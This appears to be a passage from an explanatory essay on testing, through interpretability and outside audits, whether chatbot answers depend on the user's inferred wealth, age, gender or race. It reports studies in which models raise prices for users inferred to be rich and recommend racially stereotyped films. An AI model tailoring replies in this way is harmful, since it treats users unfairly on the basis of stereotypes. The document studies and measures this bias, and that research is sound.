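Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares such cases to two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Without Suzy's rock, Billy's would still have broken the bottle, and vice versa, but it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it. Such cases are more common in neural networks than in everyday life because the networks contain a lot of redundancy. Like Heimersheim and Nanda, Mueller therefore recommends testing in both directions. In the table, adding the "poor" state to a plain request changes the flight from direct to connecting, so the state is enough by itself.

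That still doesn't establish that the state did anything in the real conversation. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's hits nothing, although it would have broken the bottle a moment later. Similarly, the word "cheapest" might stop the later layers from using the wealth state, and the table would look the same. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the components that choose the flight still respond to the state when "cheapest" is in the request. The probabilities can help too, because the state may make a connecting flight more likely even when it doesn't change the final choice.

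A display could show this user that either the request or the inferred income would have been enough to produce this answer. That is more accurate than naming only one of them, and more useful because the user would learn that rewording the request might not change the answer.

An answer can also depend on the profile without depending on the cue that produced it. Mueller retells a philosopher's example of a hiker who ducks after seeing a boulder rolling down the mountain. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have lived without the boulder. Similarly, an emoji might change the user state, and the state might affect the reply, yet deleting the emoji might leave the reply unchanged.

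### A profile that changes during the conversation

Users correct chatbots and reveal more about themselves as a conversation goes on. *Lost with a Map*, a 2026 study of how eight models keep track of changing requests, notes that a model can still represent an outdated value at the point where it entered the conversation. If a user first seems to be a beginner and later turns out to be an expert, the activations at the early messages may still encode "beginner", and attention can carry that information into the next reply. Replacing the state only at the end of the conversation could leave the earlier information in place, so researchers should also try replacing it at the earlier messages.

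Old assumptions also persist in the chatbot's own replies. When ChatGPT took Viégas for a man and suggested a suit, that suggestion stayed in the conversation. A test that keeps the conversation word for word measures only the state's effect on the latest reply. Measuring the full effect of the early assumption would require replacing the state at the first reply and regenerating the conversation from there, with a person or program playing the user.

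The meaning of a direction may also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 to separate true answers from false ones. When the model role-played a conversation about whether it was conscious, the probe's classifications of answers on that topic reversed, while its classifications of answers to general science questions mostly stayed the same. In some cases, the same steering had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

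Lampinen and colleagues didn't study user attributes, and they tested only a small set of conversations, some deliberately extreme. Their results are still a good reason to validate a user probe at the stage of the conversation where it will be used, because a direction that raises prices after one message might have a different effect after fifty.

### Several attributes at once

Wealth, age and education tend to go together, so one reply may reflect several inferences. Suppose a chatbot suggests a $200 hotel to a user it represents as rich and elderly. Replacing the wealth state lowers the price to $150, replacing the age state lowers it to $180, and replacing both lowers it to $140. Wealth accounts for $50 of the drop if we replace its state first, but only $40 if we replace the age state first. Both figures are correct, so the display's designers should show the range or explain how they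 chose one figure.

Real effects overlap in this way too. When Yan and colleagues put two kinds of demographic cue into one conversation, film recommendations changed by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes from each cue alone. The effect of one cue can also depend on the other. On Llama, replacing cues for a white user with cues for a Black user raised the share of racially stereotyped films by 26 percentage points when the conversation also contained female cues, but by only 10 when it contained male cues. An average effect of race would not be accurate for either female or male users.

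Replacing one attribute without changing another is also hard if the two tend to occur together in the training conversations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reduced this problem by spreading their training messages evenly over all combinations of gender, race and class. Researchers can then check an edit by reading the other attributes afterwards. If an edit to wealth also shifts the age reading to "younger", the test shows only that some mixture of wealth and age affected the reply.

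### Testing a chatbot from the outside

When a company doesn't expose its model's activations, outsiders can't replace the user state, but they can change a name, an emoji or a mentioned job, collect many replies to each version, and apply the same statistical test. This shows whether the answer depends on the cue, but not whether the cue acted through a picture of the user, as in Zhong and colleagues' study of how Claude treats famous users.

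The audit by Born and colleagues shows that names and pronouns change the advice, but they say it can't identify the source, which could be the training text, later training on human feedback, the system prompt or the sampling. They suggest experiments on the training data or the model's internals to find it. They also point out that a user can't see what advice an otherwise identical person would have received.

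Well-chosen cues can at least narrow down the possible explanations. To find out why an emoji leads a model to recommend more romance novels, one could compare requests with and without it from users who say they are men. If the emoji no longer makes a difference, that fits the explanation that it normally works by suggesting the user is a woman. If it still leads to more romance novels, some of its effect probably has another cause. Neither result is conclusive, because a stereotype can override what a user has stated, and an explicit statement can act as a request for tailored advice.

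Small effects also take many replies to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 standard deviations, the upper end of the range in Born and colleagues, requires about 50 replies to each version. A difference of 0.14, the lower end, requires about 800. An outsider who finds no difference in a handful of replies therefore has very little evidence that none exists.

It may be impossible to recreate an old answer. The company may have updated the model since then, and the original reply may have depended on instructions or stored memories that the user can't see. The company could keep this information and run the full test when somebody disputes an answer.

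Without it, Rosa can still start several new chats, ask about her licence in some of them as before, and add "I live in Canada" in the others. If the chatbot stops mentioning the DMV only when she adds that sentence, she has found a way to get the right office, but she still won't know whether her first answer came from an assumption about her or from what the chatbot tells everyone.
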